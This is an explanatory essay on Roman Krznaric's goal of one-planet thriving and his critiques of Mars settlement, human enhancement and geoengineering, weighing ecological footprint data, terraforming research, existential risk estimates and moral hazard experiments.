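# Roman Krznaric on Technological Fixes, Mars Settlement and Advanced AI

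## Krznaric's goal of living within one planet's means

Roman Krznaric (born 1970) is an Australian-born social philosopher who writes for general readers about long-term thinking, empathy and the uses of history. His book *History for Tomorrow* (2024) draws on the past thousand years of history for help with present problems, including the risks of AI. His earlier book *The Good Ancestor* (2020) is about what the living owe to people not yet born. In it, he argues that humanity should learn to live within the means of one planet before pursuing any grander aim. On that basis, he criticises three hopes popular in Silicon Valley: settling other planets, remaking human beings, and using new technology to repair ecological damage without changing anything else.

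Krznaric took a doctorate in politics at the University of Essex and worked on human rights in Guatemala before becoming a full-time writer. According to the biography accompanying his talk *Becoming a Better Ancestor* (2020), he holds a senior research fellowship at Oxford and belongs to the Club of Rome, the international group best known for commissioning *The Limits to Growth* (1972). He is also a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking and is building a clock in the Texas desert to keep time for ten thousand years.

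The Long Now fellowship brings him close to the people he argues with. In a 2020 FUTURES Podcast interview, *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, he said he knows many people drawn to Mars, technological solutions and transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. He even counts transhumanists among the "time rebels", his name for people who resist the short-termism of modern life, but he objects to what they want from the future.

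### Why a long view needs a goal

Krznaric names six ways of thinking long-term: deep-time humility (seeing human history as an instant in the history of the cosmos), a legacy mindset (wanting strangers in the future to remember us well), intergenerational justice, cathedral thinking (starting projects that outlast a lifetime), holistic forecasting (mapping several possible paths for civilisation) and a transcendent goal. He defines long-term as at least a hundred years. Each way of thinking counters a cause of short-termism. Logan (2022) lists the pairs in *Book review*, where the transcendent goal counters "perpetual progress", the pursuit of endless economic growth.

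A transcendent goal is a long-term purpose that guides a whole society and provides a standard for judging its projects. Krznaric's best reason for wanting one is that planning far ahead is not good in itself. Hitler planned a Thousand Year Reich, North Korea's rulers have worked to keep power in one family across generations, and Gus Levy, a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, boasted that his firm was "long-term greedy". All three could pass for cathedral thinking. In his summary of the book for the Long Now Foundation, Krznaric concludes that long-term planning needs guidance from intergenerational justice and a goal worth planning for.

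Krznaric takes the Greek word for such a goal, *telos*, from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought every society needed one, though Sagan himself dreamed of spreading humanity to other worlds. Krznaric also draws on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who held that individuals need a purpose larger than themselves to find meaning in life, and applies this idea to the whole species.

Krznaric makes that extension rather quickly. A person without a purpose may despair, but a species has no inner life, and billions of people can each have a purpose without sharing one. The examples of the Reich and Goldman Sachs are more persuasive. They show that long-term projects need some standard of judgement, but not that it must be a single goal. Luke Robert Mason, who interviewed him on the FUTURES Podcast, pressed him on whether a plural society could ever unite behind one vision. Krznaric agreed that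 there are many futures and that a Silicon Valley entrepreneur wants a different one from a Black Lives Matter activist, but he answered that nearly all such visions can fit within the goal he proposes.

### The rivals, and the case against endless growth

Among the goals he rejects, the RIBA Journal, the magazine of Britain's architects' institute, singled out escape to other planets and transhumanism in its review of the book. The most powerful rival goal today is perpetual material progress. He begins his argument against it by conceding that material progress lifted many people out of grinding poverty. He told Mason that his partner might well have died giving birth to their twins had she lived before modern medicine and public health.

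Krznaric argues that we now know the damage done by fossil fuels and material waste, which have pushed humanity past several planetary boundaries, the limits that Johan Rockström, Will Steffen and other scientists have proposed for keeping the Earth system stable. He lists climate change, biodiversity loss, ocean acidification and chemical pollution. He also claims that systems in general, including forests, children's feet and economies, follow an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off. He compares the psychologist Steven Pinker, who defends the Enlightenment story of progress, to a child who thinks a balloon can keep getting bigger without bursting.

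Defenders of growth usually answer that later generations will be richer and have better technology. This is partly why economists discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the further off they fall. Krznaric replies that no amount of money could reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. This is a good reply where losses are irreversible, but a weaker one against growth in general, because the S-curve applies to physical quantities, while GDP measures the value of what people buy and sell. An economy that grew while using less material and cleaner energy would not be expanding in the physical sense that the S-curve describes. Krznaric and the advocates of "green growth" mainly disagree about whether economies can grow this way for long, and fast enough.

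### What one-planet thriving asks for

Krznaric proposes replacing the goal of progress with one-planet thriving, which means meeting people's needs, generation after generation, without using more resources than the Earth can regenerate or producing more waste than it can absorb. These physical limits come from two rules set out by Herman Daly, a founder of ecological economics.

- Use no resource faster than nature regenerates it. Cut timber, for instance, only as fast as it grows back.
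- Emit no waste faster than nature absorbs it. Burning fossil fuels breaks this rule once the oceans, forests and other carbon sinks cannot take up the carbon dioxide.

Krznaric admitted to Mason that the rules sound almost too simple, and said the hard work lies in putting them into practice.

Krznaric takes the spirit of the goal from Janine Benyus, a biologist who helped found biomimicry, the practice of copying nature's designs. Benyus asks how other species survive for ten thousand generations, and answers that they look after the place that will look after their offspring. Krznaric draws the odd but appealing conclusion that people who want to think long-term should think less about time and more about place, and should "fall in love with" a river or a meadow. The biological claim needs qualifying, because hunger, disease and predators hold most animal populations in check, and restraint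 plays little part. His advice to love a place does not depend on that claim.

Daly's rules would not by themselves exclude the regimes that led Krznaric to look for a goal. A hereditary dictatorship could satisfy both rules by managing its forests well and balancing its carbon. Excluding such regimes depends on the word "thriving", which Krznaric explains using doughnut economics, a model by his wife, the economist Kate Raworth. Raworth asks economies to meet everyone's essential needs without damaging the systems that support life.

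It is also a little unclear whether one-planet thriving is a final goal or a precondition for other goals. Krznaric calls it the "ultimate" telos of the species, yet he says that once humanity has achieved it, we may terraform Mars as much as we like. He compares this to a mountaineer who puts the base camp in order before trying for the summit. Since a base camp serves the climb, the comparison suggests that one-planet thriving is a condition to meet before pursuing other ambitions. This weaker reading is easier to defend, and it fits his claim that the goal is compatible with many different visions.

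### Breakdown, Reform and Transformation

Krznaric uses the goal to sort possible futures into three pathways, which he adapts from researchers in global risk and scenario planning. In Breakdown, societies keep pursuing material growth, fail to respond to ecological and technological crises, and soon collapse. Reform, which he thinks more likely, is a piecemeal response that delays collapse for a time. Transformation is a deep change in values and institutions that leads to an economy that no longer depends on growth.

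Krznaric does not think collapse is inevitable. He cites the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp, who found that ancient civilisations lasted 336 years on average, but he rejects the view that climate change has already doomed ours. He reasons that nobody foresaw Europe's recovery from the Black Death either.

In this scheme, Krznaric places faith in technological solutions under Reform, alongside green growth and "reinventing capitalism". But he also counts new technologies such as blockchain among the disruptions that can let a society jump from one path to another, along with the COVID-19 pandemic and political movements such as Black Lives Matter. A new invention can therefore help Transformation if the old system does not capture it first. He told the FUTURES Podcast that he had tried to see technology as a neutral tool but had ended up sceptical of "certain kinds of technology - not all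 kinds". He asks whether each new development, including cryptocurrency, is consistent with thriving on one planet for the long term.

Transformation is the least developed of the three. Andrew Anthony, who reviewed Krznaric's book for the *Guardian*, found its solutions so far from how the world now works that one cannot tell whether they are workable or utopian. Governments have shown little sign of moving that way since. In a 2026 study, researchers used four large language models to score national strategy documents and found none that dealt meaningfully with the overuse of nature.

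### The ecological footprint and its critics

To show how far humanity is from this goal, Krznaric uses ecological footprint accounting, which compares what humanity takes from nature in a year with what nature can renew in that year. The footprint is the area of productive land and sea that people need for food, timber, fibre and buildings, plus the area needed to absorb their carbon dioxide. Dividing the footprint by the planet's biocapacity, the productive area available, gives a number of Earths. In *About Earth Overshoot Day*, the Global Footprint Network turns this comparison into a date by dividing biocapacity by the footprint and multiplying by the number of days in the year.

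Krznaric usually puts humanity's resource use at 1.6 Earths, a rate that would use up a year's supply by about 16 August (365 / 1.6 ≈ 228 days). Anthony's review reports an earlier date from the book, 29 July. That was the date for 2019, and the World Economic Forum's *The Earth has already used up its resources for the year* (2019) put the corresponding figure at 1.75 Earths. Krznaric says the number depends on how one measures.

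The latest estimate of humanity's ecological footprint is 1.73 Earths. The Global Footprint Network's *Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Falls on July 30* (2026) describes this as the largest overshoot on record, although the 2025 date was six days earlier, on 24 July. The network's *How the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Was Calculated* (2026) explains that better data, chiefly a higher estimate of how much carbon the oceans absorb, moved the date eight days later, while a year of real deterioration moved it two days earlier.

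Critics of the measure object to this sensitivity to carbon. In *Does the Shoe Fit?*, Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013) argued that the global overshoot comes entirely from carbon emissions, with no contribution from cropland, grazing land, built-up land, fishing grounds or forests. They judged the footprint too misleading for any serious use in science or policy.

The 2026 figures support their arithmetic. Carbon makes up 61 per cent of the footprint, or about 1.06 of the 1.73 Earths, which leaves roughly 0.67 for everything else. If fossil fuel emissions fell by about 70 per cent and nothing else changed, humanity would be living within one planet's means by this measure. This is consistent with the Global Footprint Network's own estimate that halving those emissions would move the date by three months.

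In *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth*, Rees and Wackernagel (2013) defended the method, which they had a large part in creating. They pointed out that their critics had not challenged its basic purpose of estimating how much ecosystem area people need both to supply what they consume and to assimilate their carbon waste. On that definition, carbon belongs in the account as much as timber. Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013) replied in *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability* that the accounts convert emissions into a hypothetical area of forest, so planting fast-growing trees could eliminate the overshoot on paper.

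Even if the critics are right, Krznaric can still show that humanity is breaking Daly's rule on waste, because we emit more carbon dioxide than the sinks absorb, which the critics do not deny. His further claim that we use resources faster than they regenerate is harder to support. The footprint's world totals for crops, timber and fish do not show this, though they can easily hide a ruined fishery or a felled forest. The planetary boundaries give him better evidence here, because they cover losses such as extinction and chemical pollution that the footprint was not designed to measure.

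The carbon arithmetic is a bigger problem for his politics. Krznaric wants an economic revolution "rather than a technological revolution", and he dismisses the switch to electric cars as a way of postponing our demise. Yet if carbon accounts for the whole overshoot, clean energy, which he would class as Reform, could close most of the gap by his own measure. The overshoot date has also stayed within a narrow range for over 15 years while the world economy grew considerably, so overshoot has not risen in step with the economy. These points don't make today's gap any smaller, and each year's overshoot adds to the damage from the last. But the number of Earths is not enough evidence to show that growth itself must end.

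### Escape, split and fix

In the same interview, Mason offered three labels for the technological hopes that the book criticises, and Krznaric adopted them. Techno-escape is the hope of securing humanity's survival by settling other worlds. Techno-split is the prospect that enhancement technology will divide humanity into two kinds of people. Techno-fix is the belief that we can carry on as we are because technology will repair the damage.

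## The argument against Mars as a refuge

The case for techno-escape starts from the risk that a single disaster could wipe out a species living on only one planet, while settling a second would leave survivors. Carl Sagan argued in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that asteroids and comets eventually endanger every inhabited planet, so a civilisation must spread to other planets if it wants to last. He also wrote in the book that humans could visit other worlds but not yet settle them, and that for now we would have to make our stand on Earth.

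Elon Musk wants to move faster. His rocket company, SpaceX, aims to make life multiplanetary and ultimately to build "a base on the Moon and cities on other planets", according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Pakaluk's *Read the Prospectus* quotes the company's reasons at length. SpaceX calls dependence on one planet a "single point of failure" and names asteroid impacts, volcanic activity, changes in the Sun and global wars among the threats.

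### Musk's plan at the end of 2026

Musk used to say he would send five uncrewed Starships, SpaceX's largest rockets, to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX would first build a "self-growing city" on the Moon, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) reported. He thought a lunar city was possible in under ten years and a Martian one in more than twenty. He still meant to start on a city on Mars within five to seven years, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to ‘self-growing city’ on the moon*, but said the Moon was the faster way to secure civilisation's future.

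Musk said on a podcast in early December 2026 that he hopes to land a Starship on Mars in five to six years, with nobody aboard for safety, and expects one to land on the Moon in late 2028, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). These latest estimates would put the first Mars landing in about 2031 or 2032.

SpaceX's board has tied part of Elon Musk's pay to settling Mars. He receives a billion shares if the company reaches a series of market values, rising to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people (Gioino, 2026, *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*). SpaceX's prospectus gives no date for the colony because it depends on new and unproven technology.

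### Krznaric's case for putting Earth first

In his essay for the Long Now Foundation, Krznaric gives three reasons for rejecting escape to other worlds as humanity's goal.

1. Making Mars habitable could take centuries, if anyone can do it at all.
2. The more we set our sights on leaving, the less likely we are to look after the Earth.
3. The Earth is the only planet we know that sustains life.

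Krznaric concludes that one-planet thriving has to come before terraforming, the remaking of a planet so that people can live on its surface. So he objects to putting terraforming first, but would accept it afterwards.

His base camp comparison explains that order. Settlers on Mars would depend on Earth as climbers depend on their camp, probably for generations, and an Earth in ecological crisis would be a poor source of supplies. But climbers usually study the route while they stock the camp, so the comparison allows for some work on Mars in the meantime.

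Krznaric supports his argument by quoting the cosmologist Martin Rees, who warns that it is "a dangerous delusion to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems". In *On the Future* (2018), Rees added that coping with climate change is easy compared with terraforming Mars. He objects to the idea of mass emigration, but hopes that privately funded adventurers will go to Mars at their own risk.

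On the FUTURES Podcast, Krznaric also cited Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015), in which about two thousand people set out for another star on a voyage lasting generations. Their attempt to settle there fails, and many turn back for Earth. Krznaric takes the story to show that people belong on the planet where they evolved. Robinson drew much the same lesson in Science Friday's *A Sci-Fi Writer Keeps His Eye on ‘Spaceship Earth’* (2015), where he said, "There is no Planet B."

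*Aurora* is weak evidence about Mars. Its voyagers are trying to reach another star, a far harder journey, and they fail because Robinson chose that outcome. In his earlier Mars trilogy, he had settlers terraform the planet in about two centuries.

### Whether anyone can make Mars habitable

Mars has a thin carbon dioxide atmosphere, with a pressure of about 6 millibars compared with roughly 1,000 on Earth. The average temperature is around −60°C. Musk has proposed melting the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons, hoping that the frozen carbon dioxide would thicken the air and trap heat.

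In 2018 the planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards added up the carbon dioxide that spacecraft had found in Mars's ice, soil and rocks. The part that people could readily release would create an atmospheric pressure of only about 20 millibars and warm the planet by less than 10°C. Warming Mars to near the melting point of water would take about 1,000 millibars. They concluded that nobody could terraform Mars with present-day technology.

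The science journalist and astrophysicist Adam Becker, author of *More Everything Forever* (2025), makes the same objection to Musk's bomb proposal in *Um, No, We're Not Colonizing Mars* (Next Big Idea Club). He adds that Musk repeated the claim after scientists corrected him.

In 2024 Samaneh Ansari, Edwin Kite and colleagues proposed getting round the shortage of carbon dioxide with tiny metal rods, about nine thousandths of a millimetre long, made from materials in Martian dust. The rods would float in the air, let sunlight through and stop heat from escaping. The team calculated that, weight for weight, they would warm Mars over 5,000 times more effectively than the best greenhouse gases. In two climate models, releasing 30 litres of rods a second warmed the planet by about 30°C or more, enough to begin melting ice. Producing that volume, nearly a million cubic metres a year, would first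 require building factories on Mars.

People could not breathe the warmer air either. In 2025 Erika DeBenedictis and colleagues, including Kite, argued that terraforming deserved serious research. They set out a sequence that starts with warming, then introduces hardy microbes, and produces a usable supply of oxygen only much later. Krznaric's timescale of "centuries" therefore still looks reasonable, perhaps even optimistic, for a Mars where people could walk about unprotected. His doubt that terraforming is possible at all is less well supported than it was in 2020, at least as far as warming is concerned.

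Settlers could live in sealed buildings without terraforming Mars, however, so Krznaric's point about terraforming does not apply to a refuge of that kind. Becker's objections still apply, because he argues that the radiation on Mars is too high, the gravity too low and the soil poisonous.

Measurements support Krznaric's account of the dangers. NASA's Curiosity rover recorded about 0.7 millisieverts of radiation a day on the surface, roughly a hundred times the natural background on Earth. An unshielded astronaut would reach NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in about two and a half years. Perchlorates, salts that interfere with the thyroid, make up around half a per cent of the soil where spacecraft have tested it.

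Becker goes too far when he says there is no plausible way round such problems. A few metres of soil on the roof would block most of the radiation, and water would wash out the perchlorates. Gravity is a harder problem. On Mars it is 38 per cent of the Earth's, and nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in it, as they would have to for a colony to serve as a refuge.

### Whether the hope of leaving weakens care for the Earth

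Krznaric's claim that dreams of other worlds make us neglect this one is about psychology and politics. He supports it with no measurements, only Rees's warning about a related but different mistake. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz expresses a similar opinion in Becker's book, which Dan Falk quotes in *A Skeptical Look at Grand Designs for the Future*. Walkowicz thinks that "backing up humanity" lets rich people avoid responsibility by pretending to hold a "Get Out of Jail Free card".

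This is plausible as a description of how some people talk, but less so as an account of what settlers would be doing. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, answers an *Economist* leader that had called it "ignoble" to hide from extinction on Mars. The post points out that the first settlers would be taking on more danger than the people they left behind, and that villagers who move uphill to avoid tsunamis do nothing shameful.

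Two historical examples are also awkward for Krznaric's argument. Astronauts on Apollo 8 photographed the Earth rising over the Moon in 1968, and environmentalists adopted the picture as a symbol of a small and fragile home. Musk built up the electric-car company Tesla alongside SpaceX. Neither example shows how the hope of a second home affects most people. Researchers could test this more directly by telling some participants that settlement is near and comparing their support for environmental spending with that of the other participants. Similar experiments have been done on geoengineering.

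Krznaric's claim that Mars draws effort away from the Earth is easiest to check by looking at money. SpaceX spent about $3 billion on research and development for Starship in 2025. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world would invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy that year, more than 700 times as much. Cancelling Starship would therefore free very little money for the climate. If Mars does draw effort away, it must do so mainly by diverting attention and political will, which are harder to measure.

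### What a second world would insure against

Sagan and Musk also start from the fact that the Earth is the only planet known to sustain life. They can argue that if everything we value depends on one planet, we should want another.

Suppose, for illustration, that any inhabited world has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in a century. If humanity lived on two worlds, each able to survive without the other, and their risks were independent, the chance of losing both in that century would be 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent.

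Now suppose that half of the danger comes from causes that strike both worlds together, so the chance of a common disaster is 5 per cent. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each world still faces a 5 per cent danger of its own, and the chance that both are lost is 0.05 × 0.05. The total chance of losing both is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05), or about 5.2 per cent.

| Where people live | Chance of losing everyone in a century |
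|---|---|
| Earth alone | 10% |
| Two self-sufficient worlds with unrelated dangers | 1% |
| Two self-sufficient worlds with half the danger in common | 5.2% |
| Earth and a colony that cannot survive without it | 10% |

The last row matters most for the next few decades. Musk accepts that the colony must be able to survive if the supply rockets stop. Becker replies that any colony Musk built would depend wholly on SpaceX for supplies. One reader of the Practical Ethics post observed that nobody has built a self-sufficient settlement even in Antarctica, where the air is breathable. Until a colony can make its own medicines, machine parts and computer chips, it does not reduce the risk of extinction and only adds to the number of people who need rescuing.

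Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential), argues that settling other planets could not make humanity safe by itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), he accepts that it would protect us from disasters that strike one world at a time. But he argues that war, disease and tyranny could spread between planets, and that an AI hostile to human interests would probably reach all of them.

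Ord's estimates strengthen the argument. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the total risk at about 1 in 6. Almost all of the danger is therefore human-made, and settlers would take much of it with them to Mars. A colony there would protect best against natural catastrophes, which are the least likely.

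Mars's distance would still offer some protection. Practical Ethics notes that a long space voyage acts as a quarantine, that slow communications limit the spread of dangerous information, and that an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. It suggests that a habitat on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages. That seems doubtful for disease and war, since the Moon is about three days away and Mars takes months to reach.

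The comparison with shelters on Earth is more damaging to the case for Mars. Becker points out that even after an asteroid strike, Earth would be more habitable than Mars is now. Mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, but none could survive unprotected on Mars. People in a sealed underground shelter, with stores of food and seed, could eventually breathe the air outside again. Practical Ethics accepts that shelters on Earth would cost far less than a Martian colony, and concludes that refuges in space are "not crazy" but may not be the best use of the money.

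### Whether settlement has to wait

Krznaric's opponents can ask why humanity should not settle Mars and look after Earth at the same time. Judging by the spending figures, it can probably afford to. They can also argue that settling Mars fits the cathedral thinking he admires, because it would take many lifetimes, and that a project that needs centuries has to begin at some point. The work might have benefits at home too. One reply under the Practical Ethics post suggests that habitats designed for Mars would make good shelters on Earth.

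However, if natural disasters were the only worry, putting off a refuge for a hundred years would add a risk of only about 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. SpaceX itself speaks of extinction-level events over millions of years, which is a reason to go eventually but not to hurry. Human-made dangers are more urgent, but they could arrive long before a colony could live without supplies from Earth. Work to prevent wars and pandemics therefore looks like better protection this century than a city on Mars. Krznaric does not make this argument, but it supports his order of priorities better than the claim that hoping to leave Earth makes us neglect it.

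Krznaric's argument does not support a strict ban on settling Mars until humanity is back within one planet's means, and he never says how strict he wants to be. Research, robotic missions and even a small base would do no obvious harm to one-planet thriving. Using Mars as an excuse for damaging the Earth would harm it, and his argument works best against that version of techno-escape.

Some on the left share Krznaric's distrust of Silicon Valley but want to keep the goal of settling other planets. Jacobin's *We Don’t Need Elon Musk to Explore the Solar System* (2021) endorses Musk's dream of a humanity spread over many planets but argues that private companies cannot achieve it. Settlement will take millennia, it argues, so only a public project could accomplish it. Rees, who also criticizes Musk's plans, would instead leave the risks to private adventurers.

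Public control would answer one of Becker's complaints, that such plans give a few billionaires power over everyone else. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82 per cent of its shareholder votes after it went public, and a colony that relied on its rockets would have little say over its own supplies. But a government programme would face the same radiation and weak gravity, and Krznaric would presumably want it to wait as well.

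## Human enhancement, geoengineering and faith in future technology

In 1998 about 20 scientists and writers issued the Transhumanist Declaration, which set out what they hoped technology would do for humanity. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes its aims of overcoming ageing, "cognitive shortcomings", involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth". The last aim is techno-escape. The others would change human beings themselves, and Krznaric fears that they would change only some of us. His objection to this techno-split is about justice and would hold even if the planet had no ecological problems.

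### Three ways of remaking people

Krznaric told the FUTURES Podcast that transhumanists have three main hopes.

- Some want to outrun ageing. They look forward to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of medical research adds more than a year to the life people have left. Between 1840 and 2000, life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose by about three months a year, so progress would have to become roughly four times faster.
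- Some want to raise human intelligence with brain implants, which might also give people perfect memories.
- Others want to upload their minds. A computer would reproduce the workings of a scanned brain, a process known as whole-brain emulation. In 2024 researchers finished mapping the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion.

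He considers many of these developments "pretty much inevitable", because people have already begun to merge with their devices. His examples are pacemakers connected to the internet and Neil Harbisson, an artist with an antenna in his skull that lets him hear colours. This is good evidence that people will accept implants, and almost none that anyone will upload a mind. But Krznaric does not need all three hopes to come true. One expensive treatment that made people much cleverer or longer-lived would be enough for his argument:

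1. Some powerful form of enhancement will arrive.
2. Rich people, probably in Silicon Valley, will get it first.
3. They will become superior in ability and may see everyone else as inferior.
4. People often treat those they see as inferior very badly.

Krznaric takes this warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Homo Deus* (2016), and readily admits that he adds nothing original. Harari advises looking at how colonial rulers treated their subjects in the 19th century, or at how humans treat animals today. He is also confident, perhaps too confident, that the technology will work. According to slides from WU Vienna, a business university, 92 per cent of Harari's 60 claims about technology take an inflated view of it.

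Transhumanists can answer that new technologies start as luxuries and then spread, as mobile phones did. HIV treatment also spread, but activists and governments had to fight for it, and millions of people died waiting. When effective drug combinations appeared in 1996, a year's treatment cost over $10,000, and almost nobody in Africa could afford it. A generic manufacturer offered the drugs for about $350 in 2001, and by the end of 2024 nearly 32 million people worldwide were taking them. A head start could matter even more with enhancement, because enhanced people could use their greater intelligence to earn more and buy the next improvement first.

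Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, challenged the rest of the argument in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He was answering bioethicists who feared that "posthumans" would enslave or slaughter ordinary people. Bostrom thought humanity was unlikely to divide cleanly into two species, since people would choose different modifications and end up spread along a continuum. He argued that societies already hold people of very unequal strength and intelligence under one law, and that over time they have extended full moral status to more people, including women and those without property. He also distinguished dignity as the basic respect owed to every person from dignity as a kind of excellence that people have in different degrees. In his view, posthumans could have both without taking either from anyone else.

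This is a good answer to the idea of two warring species. It is less reassuring about domination, because wealth also varies along a continuum and the rich still get their way.

Krznaric partly agrees with Bostrom. He expects the enhanced people of the next couple of centuries to be "'we', not 'them'", cyborgs who still fall in love, look for a purpose and get anxious. The dangerous split would come later, when neither side could recognise the other's feelings.

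His own comparison with colonialism weakens this claim. Colonial subjects belonged to the same species as their rulers, and also fell in love and got anxious, but this did not protect them because they lacked power in the form of votes, weapons and courts that would hear them. If the comparison is sound, a split between enhanced and unenhanced people could become dangerous long before anyone stopped being recognisably human, and equal rights and public access to enhancement would protect people better than fellow feeling. The argument does not require a ban on the technology.

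### Geoengineering and the missing test planet

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. Some methods remove carbon dioxide from the air. Krznaric's main target is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Aircraft would most likely spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny reflective droplets. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 also put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and it cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or so.

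Krznaric argues that nobody can test a geoengineering scheme on several planets first. Trying it on Earth might stop the Asian monsoon, in which case "billions of people will perish", and he argues that we have no right to impose that risk on future generations.

The first point is mostly right, because no small experiment can show what decades of spraying would do to rainfall across a continent. Computer models and volcanic eruptions give some guidance, and in 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research that includes small outdoor experiments.

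The monsoon claim goes further than the evidence. Models suggest that heavy use of sulphates would disturb tropical rain. In SciDev.Net, Williamson reports a study in which a massive injection could reduce tropical rainfall by 30 per cent, leaving Indonesia's wettest years as dry as its droughts are now. But the effect depends heavily on the dose. In 2019 Peter Irvine and colleagues modelled a dimming of the Sun that offset only half the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Less than 0.4 per cent of ice-free land saw greater changes in water availability or extreme rainfall than without the dimming. Real droplets would have less predictable effects than a dimmer Sun, but a weaker monsoon is still a more realistic fear than its disappearance.

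Krznaric's claim about rights draws on an argument in *Future generations deserve good ancestors. Will you be one?* (2020). He extends the Golden Rule to future people, arguing that we have a duty not to impose dangers on them that we would refuse to accept ourselves. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger. The shooter is negligent however far away the stranger was, and Parfit thought that distance in time didn't excuse the harm either.

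The worry about later generations has a stronger version, which concerns what happens when the spraying stops rather than its effect on the monsoon. Droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If people sprayed for decades, went on emitting and then stopped suddenly, the warming that the droplets had masked would return very fast, which researchers call termination shock. Two of them have argued that fairly simple policies could keep the risk small, but the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon replies that they rely on "heroically optimistic assumptions" about global cooperation. An article on PreventionWeb adds that leaders thinking about the next election would be tempted to keep extending the programme to preserve business as usual. Krznaric attacks this kind of short-termism throughout his book, and here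 it would leave later generations with a programme they could not safely stop.

### Which way precaution points

Krznaric invokes the precautionary principle, the rule that we should restrain actions that risk grave or irreversible harm even before anyone has proved the harm. Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio adopted a milder version, agreeing that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A supporter of geoengineering could present the spraying as one of those measures, so Krznaric needs the stronger rule, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act.

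The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the stronger form of the precautionary principle defeats itself. Acting and not acting both carry risks, so a rule against taking serious risks forbids both. Continued warming is also an experiment on our only planet. Jesse Reynolds, an expert on geoengineering policy, told the columnist Clara Ferreira Marques that the choice is between one risk and another, and that no low-risk path remains. Some philosophers still defend the principle. In *Renewing the Precautionary Principle for the Development of Complex System Technologies*, Nicholson (2022) argues against the complaint that, for such technologies, the principle arbitrarily favours caution by ignoring what we lose when we hold back.

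Krznaric can answer more simply that cutting emissions quickly reduces the danger from warming without putting any monsoon at risk, so precaution favours it over geoengineering as long as it remains an option. But a generation facing three degrees of warming, with emissions still high, would have only dangerous options left and could not use the precautionary principle to choose between them. Sunstein's own proposal for cases where the possible outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can estimate their probabilities is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. That would still require comparing a failed monsoon with, say, a collapsing ice sheet.

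This is a reason to find out more before anyone has to choose. Mongabay's *The case for geoengineering Earth's climate future* (2022), an interview with Wake Smith about his book *Pandora's Toolbox*, argues for research on the grounds that later generations may need these tools and so deserve to inherit the knowledge of whether they work. Krznaric's temporal Golden Rule seems to support this, since most of us would rather our grandparents had studied a dangerous technology than left us to try it in an emergency.

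### Whether the promise of a fix delays action

Krznaric thinks that faith in technology lets people "continue doing what we're already doing". He repeated the complaint in a 2026 interview with the journalist Azahara Palomeque, *Mirar al pasado puede ayudar a orientarnos en este presente turbulento*, saying he was frustrated with politicians who wait for technology to solve everything. Researchers have tested one form of this idea, often called "moral hazard", by studying whether people who hear about geoengineering become less willing to cut emissions.

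*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*, by Christine Merk and Gernot Wagner, describes a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people. Merk and Wagner compared messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal with ordinary climate messages and measured people's support for a large American environmental charity. The geoengineering messages mostly neither raised nor lowered that support, except when they came from extreme messengers or used extreme framings.

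*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller survey experiment with 2,509 US residents. Balanced information about solar geoengineering did not change average support for cutting emissions, and it may have raised support among people who were initially less supportive. It also made participants more likely to think that climate change was daunting and that solving it would require decarbonising.

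These results count against a simple version of Krznaric's claim. However, they concern balanced messages, which a fossil fuel company or an anxious minister would have no reason to send. The experiments also cannot detect an effect that works through prices and doesn't require anyone to become complacent. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), named after the financial option that protects investors from losses, presents an economic model of such an effect. In the model, geoengineering lowers temperatures, so the best carbon tax falls too. Emissions then rise, fossil fuels become more valuable and the green transition slows. The lower tax also weakens the incentive to invent the technologies for which geoengineering was supposed to buy time.

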